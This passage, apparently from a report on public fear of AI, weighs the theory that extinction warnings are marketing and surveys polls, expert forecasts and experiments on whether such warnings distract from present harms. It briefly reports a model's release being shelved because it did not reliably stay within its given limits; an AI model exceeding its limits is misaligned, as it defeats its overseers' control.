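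Regulation can also favour large companies, which can afford lawyers, licences and safety tests that would ruin a small rival or a group of volunteers who give their models away. Economists call an industry's bending of the rules to its own advantage regulatory capture, and fear of extinction would be a very good excuse for such rules. Altman told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models, and signed the extinction statement two weeks later. In June, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied officials in Brussels to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law that would have affected it, which suggests that the company welcomed regulation only if it could choose the rules.

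The signatures give this theory some support. Altman and Hassabis signed the statement that required nothing of their companies. Neither signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, and the Future of Life Institute didn't name either among the supporters of a ban on superintelligence. Musk signed the pause letter, but he founded his own AI company, xAI, in the same month, so he would have benefited from a pause by its competitors.

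However, the theory doesn't easily explain where the warnings come from, because some came too early. Turing, Wiener and Good had no AI company to promote. OpenAI didn't exist when the first open letter appeared in January 2015, and many of its signatories were academics.

Warnings from people who left AI companies are hard to explain as attempts to raise those companies' value. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take his shares away. NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested. Former employees may have other motives, such as resentment or promoting a book, but they are unlikely to be trying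 to raise the value of a company they have just accused of recklessness.

Coxon responded to the marketing theory by writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." He added that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express more fear in private. If that's accurate, the public warnings understate what company leaders believe, the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts. He is one witness, but colleagues spoke up after him, which makes it less likely that he invented his account.

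The pauses of 2026 are harder to interpret. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it had been given. Anthropic suspended some tests and some of its riskier training for several weeks. The cost of these pauses is hard to estimate, but a company competing for customers doesn't normally delay its best product for publicity.

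OpenAI might well have paused to avoid another break-in. By September it faced a Senate investigation over Hugging Face, and any company in that position would want to look careful. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI took the risk of further accidents seriously, but weaker evidence that its leaders fear extinction.

Commercial interest also fails to explain who disagrees with the warnings. If talk of doom helped sell AI, every company that sells AI should join in. Yet Mark Zuckerberg implied in September 2026 that the industry had no need to slow down, even though his company, Meta, had delayed one of its own models over safety. People who suspect regulatory capture can reply that a slowdown helps whoever is ahead, and Meta was behind. That explanation fits Musk less well, because he competes with both OpenAI and Anthropic but still supported Amodei.

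A more modest version of the theory is compatible with these objections. Company leaders may sincerely fear what they are building and still prefer the warnings and rules that burden them least. Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators is more demanding than the 2023 statement, but far less demanding than the ban that the Future of Life Institute wants. According to therandomarchivist, the *Washington Post* found little sign in October that the executives' earlier calls to slow down had led to an industry-wide slowdown.

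The same satirist suspects that the executives' fears are genuine, and suggests another motive for publishing them, which is that the executives want people to remember their worry if things go horribly wrong.

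## What surveys show about who is afraid, and of what

Two US polls in the news in September 2026, taken less than two weeks apart, produced three different but accurate figures: 73% of Americans worried about AI threatening human survival, 63% thought AI could destroy humanity, and 17% thought it almost certainly would.

### Two polls and three headlines

Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September for its poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

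Eleven days earlier, when the resignation at Anthropic was still in the news, the research firm Public First had surveyed 2,064 people online about the same danger for Politico. Respondents chose a description of the risk rather than a level of concern. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico added up all three answers, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes its conclusion that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day."

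How concerned people are about an outcome depends on how likely they think it is, how bad it would be, and their temperament. A woman who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone could reasonably tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, since 5% is a high chance of losing everyone she knows. She would not be among Politico's 17%, but she might call the risk significant, moderate or low, because Politico's answers had no numbers attached. Her brother might also put the chance at 5% but tell Quinnipiac that he isn't very concerned, because he rarely worries.

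Quinnipiac's wording was also easier to agree with, since a person only had to be somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" be a threat, without believing that it will be. Still, both polls found that most Americans don't dismiss the idea and that far fewer choose the strongest answer.

News outlets misreported some of these results. Landymore (2026) reported the Politico poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, although the risk question didn't ask how people felt. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in its subheading that about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk", but that share saw at least a moderate risk. Only 26% gave the moderate answer, and 37% chose one of the two stronger ones.

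### What changes when the question changes

Pollsters have to keep asking the same question to find out whether fear has grown. Our World in Data, a research site that collects long-run statistics, notes that few surveys about AI do this. One of the exceptions is the polling company YouGov, which has asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race.

In April 2023, shortly after the letter calling for a six-month pause, YouGov asked 20,810 adults the question and found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, 46% in total. MarketingProfs reported that the total was 43% that November and had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024. At the start of April 2026, it was back up to 45% (YouGov, 2026).

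The last survey had a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points, so the first small drop may be chance. The fall to 36% and the recovery are both too large to be chance alone. The recovery came before the break-in at Hugging Face and the resignation at Anthropic, so neither event can have caused it.

Quinnipiac's 73% isn't directly comparable with the YouGov figures in this series, so it doesn't show that fear rose sharply over the summer. YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, which is worse than threatening its survival, and let people say they weren't sure. In April, 18% did, whereas only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Even if all of YouGov's unsure respondents had said they were concerned, the total would have been 63%. The remaining difference is probably due partly to the wording and partly to the events of the summer, but the two polls don't show how much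 each contributed.

In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of respondents were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A few weeks later, 45% were concerned that AI would. The gap is within the margin of error, but the first figure should have been clearly higher, because "a technology" covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI. People probably respond to whatever the words bring to mind rather than thinking the question through. "AI" brings to mind recent warnings about extinction, while "a technology" may bring to mind a phone.

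Other pollsters have changed the question further:

- Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, which asked whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct. In May and June 2026, 27% thought it was.
- Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports a poll from around 1 March 2026, in which 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. That is close to the fear of uprising, but nobody has to die.
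- The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of Americans thought advanced AI very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects excellent safeguards can agree with that.
- In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let people pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Only 16% picked robots or AI.

| Poll | What it measured | Result |
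|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned, 38% very |
| Politico and Public First, September 2026 | Size of the risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate, 17% almost certain |
| Fox News, February–March 2026 | Concern that AI will take control of humans | 52% extremely or very |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 45% concerned, 18% very |
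| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether extinction from AI is likely | 27% likely |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Up to three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% picked AI |

None of these questions specifies a time frame either, so someone who expects AI to kill us in 2030 can give the same answer as someone who expects it in the year 3000. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, handled this better by asking 2,444 Americans about extinction within ten years and, separately, within fifty.

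### Fear of becoming less human

YouGov's April 2026 survey is the most useful for comparing the two broad fears, because it asked the same people about both on the same scale. Each respondent saw ten possible harms, chosen at random from a list of fifteen, and later answered the question about the end of the human race.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
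| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 23% |
| Less human creativity and drive | 50% | 28% |
| More dependence on technology | 49% | 28% |
| Less face-to-face contact | 47% | 31% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 31% |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 28% |
| The end of the human race | 18% | 27% |

Far more people are very concerned about losing creativity or human company than about extinction. A different YouGov survey a month earlier found that 79% were concerned about technology's effect on children's development, though that question covered all technology, including social media.

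Large majorities worry about dehumanisation in all three senses. The top row is closest to the loan applicant's complaint because it concerns decisions that no person oversees. The next three rows concern lost capacities and relationships, and the fifth concerns the translator's fear of being replaced.

These answers don't show that people think losing creativity would be worse than extinction. They may think it's more likely, or that it has already begun. Extinction also can't be partial, whereas someone can be very concerned about a fairly small change in how often people meet.

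Pew Research Center avoided some of these problems by asking what people expect to happen. In its June 2025 survey of 5,023 US adults, 53% said AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16% said it would make them better. Half expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5% expected it to make them better. These predictions are easier to interpret than answers about how concerned people are, and researchers can partly check them against studies of people who use AI.

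Experts in one survey shared the public's worry about relationships but disagreed about creative thinking. In early 2025, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center published a survey of about 300 technology specialists, who predicted how AI would affect twelve human traits by 2035. More of them expected harm than benefit for nine traits, including empathy, deep thinking and a sense of purpose. They were more hopeful about creativity, decision-making and curiosity. The centre invited people it considered knowledgeable rather than drawing a random sample, so other specialists might have answered differently.

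Many people who fear dehumanisation apparently expect it to happen mainly to others. In the April 2026 survey, 46% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society, but only 28% expected one on their own lives. While 64% of all respondents thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country, 36% of those with jobs were concerned about losing work or pay because of it.

Polls provide very little evidence about fears of societal collapse because pollsters ask about jobs, propaganda or extinction, and seldom about courts, banks and tax offices failing. A UK survey by King's College London came closer than most by asking about civil unrest, but that still falls short of collapse, since a country can have riots while its institutions keep working.

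### The new political divide in the United States

Until recently, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether they feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned, according to Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). The parties were level by 2025. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned.

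The national figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026 because Democrats became more worried while Republicans became less so. Most of the change was among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Concern among moderates in both parties hardly changed.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals worried about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Conservatives seem to have become more relaxed about AI in daily life but no less worried that it will end humanity. Liberals became more worried about both.

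Whether the gap looks large depends on the question. When YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported on a September poll about AI risks in general, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called them very serious. In the Politico poll the difference was smaller, and it didn't come from the strongest answer, since 17% of each side thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. It came mainly from the next answer down, as 26% of people on the left and 17% on the right saw a significant risk. (Politico sorted people by how they had voted in 2024.)

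Two other surveys seem to contradict the new pattern. Clearer Thinking, which runs psychology studies, compared 16 concerns about AI and found that politics had no significant effect on how worried people were overall. The data are from October 2025, according to the technical report by Travis M. That timing probably explains the result, since Pew had found the parties equally worried a few months before.

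The Fox News poll is harder to explain. In March 2026, very conservative voters were among the most worried about AI taking control of humans, at 63%, and Republicans were above average at 58%. Conservatives may worry more about losing control to machines than about other AI risks, or they may have become less worried between March and September, but a single poll can't show which explanation is right.

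None of these surveys asked people why they had changed their minds. The simplest explanation is that people follow their party's leaders. President Trump wants the United States to win the race to build AI and has rejected limits on it, which gives Republicans a reason to worry less and Democrats a reason to worry more. But the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share barely changed. Democrats' growing pessimism about jobs could also come from following party leaders, or it could be what made them more worried about AI.

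Age matters somewhat. In the August 2025 list of likely causes of extinction, 21% of adults under 30 picked AI, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) reports that young people's excitement has also dropped. Yet demographics predict little about how worried any one person is. Clearer Thinking's statistical model explained only 8% of the variation in overall worry, and only being a woman and being spiritual had noticeable, though modest, effects.

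A lack of knowledge about AI doesn't explain the fear well either. In the late 2024 YouGov survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. They were rating their own knowledge, though, and some may have learned about AI mainly from warnings.

### Fear in other countries

Politico and Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Canada, the UK, France, Germany and Spain. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a report in Ukrainian, between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. On average, 12% thought it almost certain. The American figure was unusually high at 17%, although the share of Americans who saw at least a moderate risk was similar to that in the other countries.

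In each of the six countries, 45% to 51% of respondents supported a pause in developing more powerful AI systems, while 31% to 40% preferred to continue. This agreement is striking because most of the leading AI companies are American and the other five countries have less to lose from a pause. Small differences between countries are less meaningful, because the margin of error is 2.2 points and French or German speakers may not understand the translations of "moderate" or "significant" quite as English speakers do.

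When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick three likely causes of extinction, 9% to 16% included AI and 53% to 65% included nuclear war. The US was at the top of the range for AI, as it was for the strongest answer in Politico's survey.

All of these countries are Western and fairly rich. Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries covered a wider range and found much larger differences, though its question was about AI in daily life rather than extinction. Half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea. South Koreans use a lot of advanced technology, so fear of AI doesn't simply follow from exposure to it. It would be useful to know how Koreans answer the extinction question, because people could be happy with AI at work and still fear losing control of it.

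### How the public compares with experts

Surveys of experts usually ask for a probability, which is less vague than words like "concerned" and "moderate". AI Impacts, a research group, ran the largest in 2023, with answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run result of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad.

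Wording also affected experts' answers, as it did for the people who feared AI more than technology. AI Impacts asked one group of researchers for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. It asked another group for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, and the median was 10%. The second outcome can't be more likely, because it is only one way of reaching the first. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

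The wording of the question also affected the dates. Researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the survey asked instead about machines being able to do every occupation, the date was 2116, nearly seventy years later. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been much closer, and quoting only one of them leaves out this disagreement.

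In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared experts with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Participants spent months exchanging arguments and were rewarded for persuading one another. The median AI expert still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, their figures were 12% and about 2%.

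Those forecasts predate ChatGPT, so they may no longer reflect either group's views on extinction. The institute asked about dates again in April and May 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute's definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The groups' membership had changed since 2022, but the results suggest that someone can expect very capable AI fairly soon without thinking it will kill everyone.

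The experts' median of 5% is a probability, while the public's 63% and 73% are shares of people, so comparing them doesn't show that the public is more frightened. Most AI researchers in the 2023 survey could have told Politico that they saw a moderate risk. The two groups differ most clearly at the top of the scale, where 17% of Americans say that destruction is almost certain and few researchers would agree.

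AI experts are much more hopeful than the public about AI's overall effect. In Pew surveys from 2024, 56% of experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Many hopeful researchers are still worried about extreme outcomes. About two-thirds of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Many experts work in AI, which might make them too hopeful, but they also know more about how the systems work.

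### How much the fears matter to people

A person can tick "very concerned" in two seconds and never think about the subject again. Some answers aren't sincere, either. In YouGov's list of likely causes of extinction, 3% of respondents picked a zombie apocalypse and 2% an alien invasion. If a few percent of people are joking or clicking at random, they could account for some of the 17% who told Politico destruction was almost certain, but not all of them.

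Ranking questions show more about how much a fear matters, because people have to leave something out. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI would probably make humanity extinct, but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction without putting AI in their top two, so only about 2% did both. Most of the voters who put AI in their top two must therefore have had other reasons, such as jobs or data centres.

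Jain's headline claim that the quarter "don't care" goes too far, because a voter may care about extinction but think no politician can prevent it, or may need to vote on the price of food this year. But if 27% of voters really expected AI to kill their children, and thought the government could stop it, AI would surely be a bigger political issue than it is. Many of them probably think of extinction as a remote event, like the sun burning out.

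Surveys that limit how many fears people can pick from a list can also mislead, because picking one leaves less room for others. In August 2025, 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans picked AI as a likely cause of extinction. But 56% of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left many Democrats with only two more choices. The lower figure for Democrats therefore doesn't show that they thought AI less dangerous.

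Open-ended questions test whether people mention a fear that nobody has suggested to them. When Pew asked people who rated the risks of AI as high to explain why, the most common theme was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. People also raised this fear in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, along with the fear of uncontrollable AI. Pollsters therefore don't create either fear merely by listing it, though fewer people bring up losing control than say they are concerned about it when a pollster describes it. These people already knew that the subject was AI, so the 6% figure from The Argument's poll is a better guide to how often voters put AI ahead of other political issues.

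People's stated views on AI policy depend on the options a survey gives them. Politico offered a choice between pausing and continuing development, and 48% of Americans chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. Some people who chose the pause in Politico's survey probably wanted slower development, which it didn't offer as an option.

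Support for AI rules doesn't depend on fear of extinction. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, found that its respondents supported six AI safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, more than the 73% who were concerned about human survival. People were also more worried about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents doing it by themselves, by 52% to 33%.

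Quinnipiac University's earlier poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), found that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it got worse. The two may be compatible. A student who thinks chatbots are making her generation stupid might still use one because she has an essay due and knows her classmates are using them.

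## What experiments show about the effect of extinction warnings

Polls measure how many people worry about extinction, but not whether warnings made them worry or whether they now care less about other dangers. Experiments can help answer both questions. Researchers show a warning to some participants, chosen at random, and compare their answers with those of participants who didn't see it.

### The distraction claim

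The largest of these experiments on extinction warnings tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI does now, such as biased decisions and misinformation. An editorial in *Nature* made this claim in June 2023, the month after the one-sentence statement on extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two critics of the AI industry, made a similar argument in *Scientific American* that year.

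The claim is older than ChatGPT. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligent machines are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make such machines the greatest risk.

The claim that extinction warnings distract from AI's present harms could be true of individuals or of institutions. A woman who reads about extinction might worry less about her bank's credit-scoring program. Or she might worry as much as before, but her newspaper might drop its investigation of the bank to cover extinction, and politicians and charitable foundations might lose interest too. An experiment on readers can show whether their concerns change, but not whether newspapers, politicians and foundations shift their attention.

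### Three experiments on readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether extinction warnings distract individuals from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, each with different participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

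Three groups of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. A fourth group, the control, read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the groups' reactions.

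Participants in February then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how great its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

| Effect of reading extinction headlines on ratings of | February | May | June |
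|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that was still statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few striking results will turn up by chance.

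The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But when the June participants answered on a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points and no longer significant after the correction, so the effect is uncertain.

If extinction warnings distracted people, the last three rows of the table should contain negative numbers. The only one is May's fall of 0.42 points in how serious people thought present harms would be, and after the correction it narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of P < 0.05 (P = 0.051). The larger June experiment found a small rise instead. Judging by the published P value, the true June effect could plausibly lie between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. That rules out a large distraction effect from these headlines but not a slight one, so the title's "do not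 distract" is a little too strong.

In June, participants in every experimental group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said respondents were "much more worried" about present risks, but these ratings didn't measure worry. AI already makes biased decisions, so anyone should rate such decisions as more likely within ten years than the end of humanity.

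More strangely, participants rated the *impact* of the two kinds of harm about equally. The scale may have limited some of them, since a person who gives biased decisions a 9 can only give extinction a 10. Others may not have taken the catastrophe literally.

### Why five headlines can't stand in for years of news

By 2024, the people in the control group had lived through more than a year of news about ChatGPT, open letters and extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably seen many already. A test that takes a few minutes can't show whether repeated warnings gradually crowd out other concerns or whether people get used to them and stop paying attention.

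The questionnaire may also have undone any distraction. The researchers asked everyone about present harms by name, which brought those harms back to mind. In ordinary life, a distracted person doesn't think about biased decisions at all, because the conversation is about something else. An open question some weeks later, such as "What worries you about AI?", would better show whether the warnings had pushed other worries aside.

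### Attention to present harms since 2023

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against "a simple individual-level distraction hypothesis", but leaves open how extinction warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

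Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, divided the institutional claim into four supposed effects of extinction talk:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate the debate on policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It helps companies steer discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to legislate for future systems.

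Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that extinction talk causes any of these effects. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than extinction talk. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their industries, but by playing down the risks. Swoboda and colleagues add that interest in one danger of AI can lead people to others, so attention to one need not reduce attention to the rest. They accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, a developer that spends its safety budget on removing bias from training data may do nothing about existential risk.

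They argue more convincingly that critics haven't proved the claim than that it is false. Some evidence supports the critics, such as Altman's remark about Yudkowsky's influence on the founding of OpenAI. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which ran several of the campaigns that critics call a distraction.

For figures, Swoboda and colleagues rely on a comparison that Grunewald, who works on AI governance, made in 2023. He looked at several signs of attention before and after that spring's warnings:

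- **Google searches.** He estimated how interest in existential risk affected searches for 14 people, organisations and topics connected with present harms, after allowing for interest in AI generally. Searches fell for copyright and AI ethics, and rose for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. For the other ten, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.
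- **Followers on Twitter.** People known for criticising present harms gained followers at least as fast during and after the warnings as before.
- **Grants.** In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant.
- **New policies.** American proposals and orders continued to cover present harms.

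These figures make a collapse of interest in present harms very unlikely, but a smaller loss could be hidden in them. ChatGPT made almost every AI subject more popular at once, so campaigners against bias may have gained attention and still have gained less than they would have without the extinction warnings. The search model can't fully separate the warnings from other events, such as a lawsuit that sends people looking for news about copyright. Searches for a campaigner's name also measure fame better than influence. The grants are few, foundations often plan them months ahead, and the data end within a year of the warnings. (Grunewald himself called each kind of evidence weak, and said that he worked closer to the people concerned about extinction than to their critics.)

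Later search data suggest that extinction never got much public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the open letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. This fits the small share of news articles that mention extinction. But ministers and foundation directors may pay attention to different things from people using Google.

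Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to develop like a normal technology, has said that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks it has proved wrong about AI policy campaign groups as well as individuals, because groups focused on safety and groups focused on ethics have often benefited from each other's work.

### Whether warnings lead people to act

Trippenbach and colleagues criticise extinction warnings for a different reason, arguing that they don't get people to act. They say people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to dangers that resemble something in their own lives.

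In October 2025, researchers tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

This is good evidence about which message a campaign should print if it can print only one. It doesn't show that extinction warnings have no effect, because even the lowest-ranked message can persuade people. The test also didn't measure whether anyone signed a petition or wrote to a politician. The people who ran it work in advocacy, so they were looking for messages that would mobilise people.

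An experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford, described in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, did find effects on opinion. It tested frightening, hopeful and mixed messages about existential risk on 1,200 Americans, with a control group for comparison. The frightening messages most increased people's sense of the risk and their support for a six-month pause. The hopeful messages most increased support for regulation, apparently because they convinced people that regulation could work. Both kinds made people more inclined to read and talk about the subject. A warning that proposes no remedy, like the extinction statement of May 2023, may therefore frighten people without winning much support for any particular law.

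But people often don't do what they tell researchers they will do. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested this with real petitions in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), although their messages were about jobs rather than extinction. In late 2024, they randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read either a statement by a fictitious politician or nothing. The politician predicted that AI and automation would be bad for workers, good for the economy, or both, and promised policies to match.

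Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign any of three petitions. The optimistic and mixed statements reduced willingness to sign by 3 to 3.5 points. The paper's subtitle says that "politicizing AI" reduces mobilisation, but the results clearly support this only for the optimistic and mixed statements.

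Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, and only about 3% did. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of them again about two months later, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on their views on policy. Two governments had changed or fallen in the meantime, which may have helped to erase the effect, but the effect of a single message about extinction might well fade that quickly anyway.

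Studies without a comparison group have reported larger effects. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70% after a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. People who choose to attend such a talk are unusual, and this audience's median estimate beforehand was already ten times the one AI researchers gave to a similar question. Wilson found in a pilot study that 52% of readers became more concerned about catastrophic risks after one short article, but readers who have just finished a warning may feel obliged to say that it worked. Such research is also difficult to run. AI Impacts repeated its informal poll, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, until it had run it four times, because it found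 the first results "very confusing".

Warnings might also make people give up. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues from economic theory that people who accept a higher risk of extinction become more impatient, because they are less likely to be around to enjoy the future. With a 1% risk each year, humanity has about a 74% chance of surviving for thirty years, and with a 5% risk it has about 21%. Spending money now to benefit people in thirty years therefore looks less worthwhile when the risk is higher. However, there is also more to gain from reducing a larger risk, so someone who thinks prevention would work may have a stronger reason to pay for it. The experiments above measured beliefs, opinions and petitions, which are weak evidence of whether people had become fatalistic or how long they stayed frightened.

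### Messages about dehumanisation

None of these randomised experiments tested the message that AI makes people less human. Battiston and colleagues came close with their statement about lost jobs, as did Trippenbach and colleagues with their messages about children.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest to a test. In these focus groups, conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened to a script. In July, the claim that "AI is making people dumber" did badly because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber, although they worried about its effects on children. For the August sessions, Engagious replaced it with "AI is dehumanizing", which scored much better, especially with liberals.

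The new wording may have worked because it doesn't insult the listener and is vague enough for one person to think of a lost job and another of a lonely child. But Engagious gave no scores, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which conservatives didn't find convincing. The August script instead described the break-in at Hugging Face, which most participants hadn't heard of and many found horrifying. The story made catastrophic risks seem much more plausible, and may have made people more willing to believe the rest of the script.

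The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* asked American voters to react to quotations from prominent people without naming the speakers. One of the two quotations with the highest net agreement was a claim that AI works against the working man's liberty and worth. This is in effect a complaint about dehumanisation, but voters may have agreed with it before they read it. To find out whether such a message changes minds, researchers would have to show it to a random half of their participants. They would also need separate versions about how people are treated, what they can do and whether anyone needs them, since a voter could be moved by only one of these.

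## What studies show about AI's effects on skills, relationships and work

Many Americans expect AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and forming relationships, and researchers have started to test such predictions by studying people who use AI. The most informative studies randomly assign who uses AI, because people who choose to talk to a chatbot for hours a day probably already differed from everyone else.

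### Seeing people as less human

The loan applicant objects to being treated as a thing. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, tested whether humanlike machines make ordinary people readier to treat others that way. Their theory has three steps:

1. A machine that seems to have feelings strikes people as more humanlike.
2. People's ideas of machines and of humans then move closer together.
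3. Even a humanlike machine ranks well below a person, so people in general come to seem less human.

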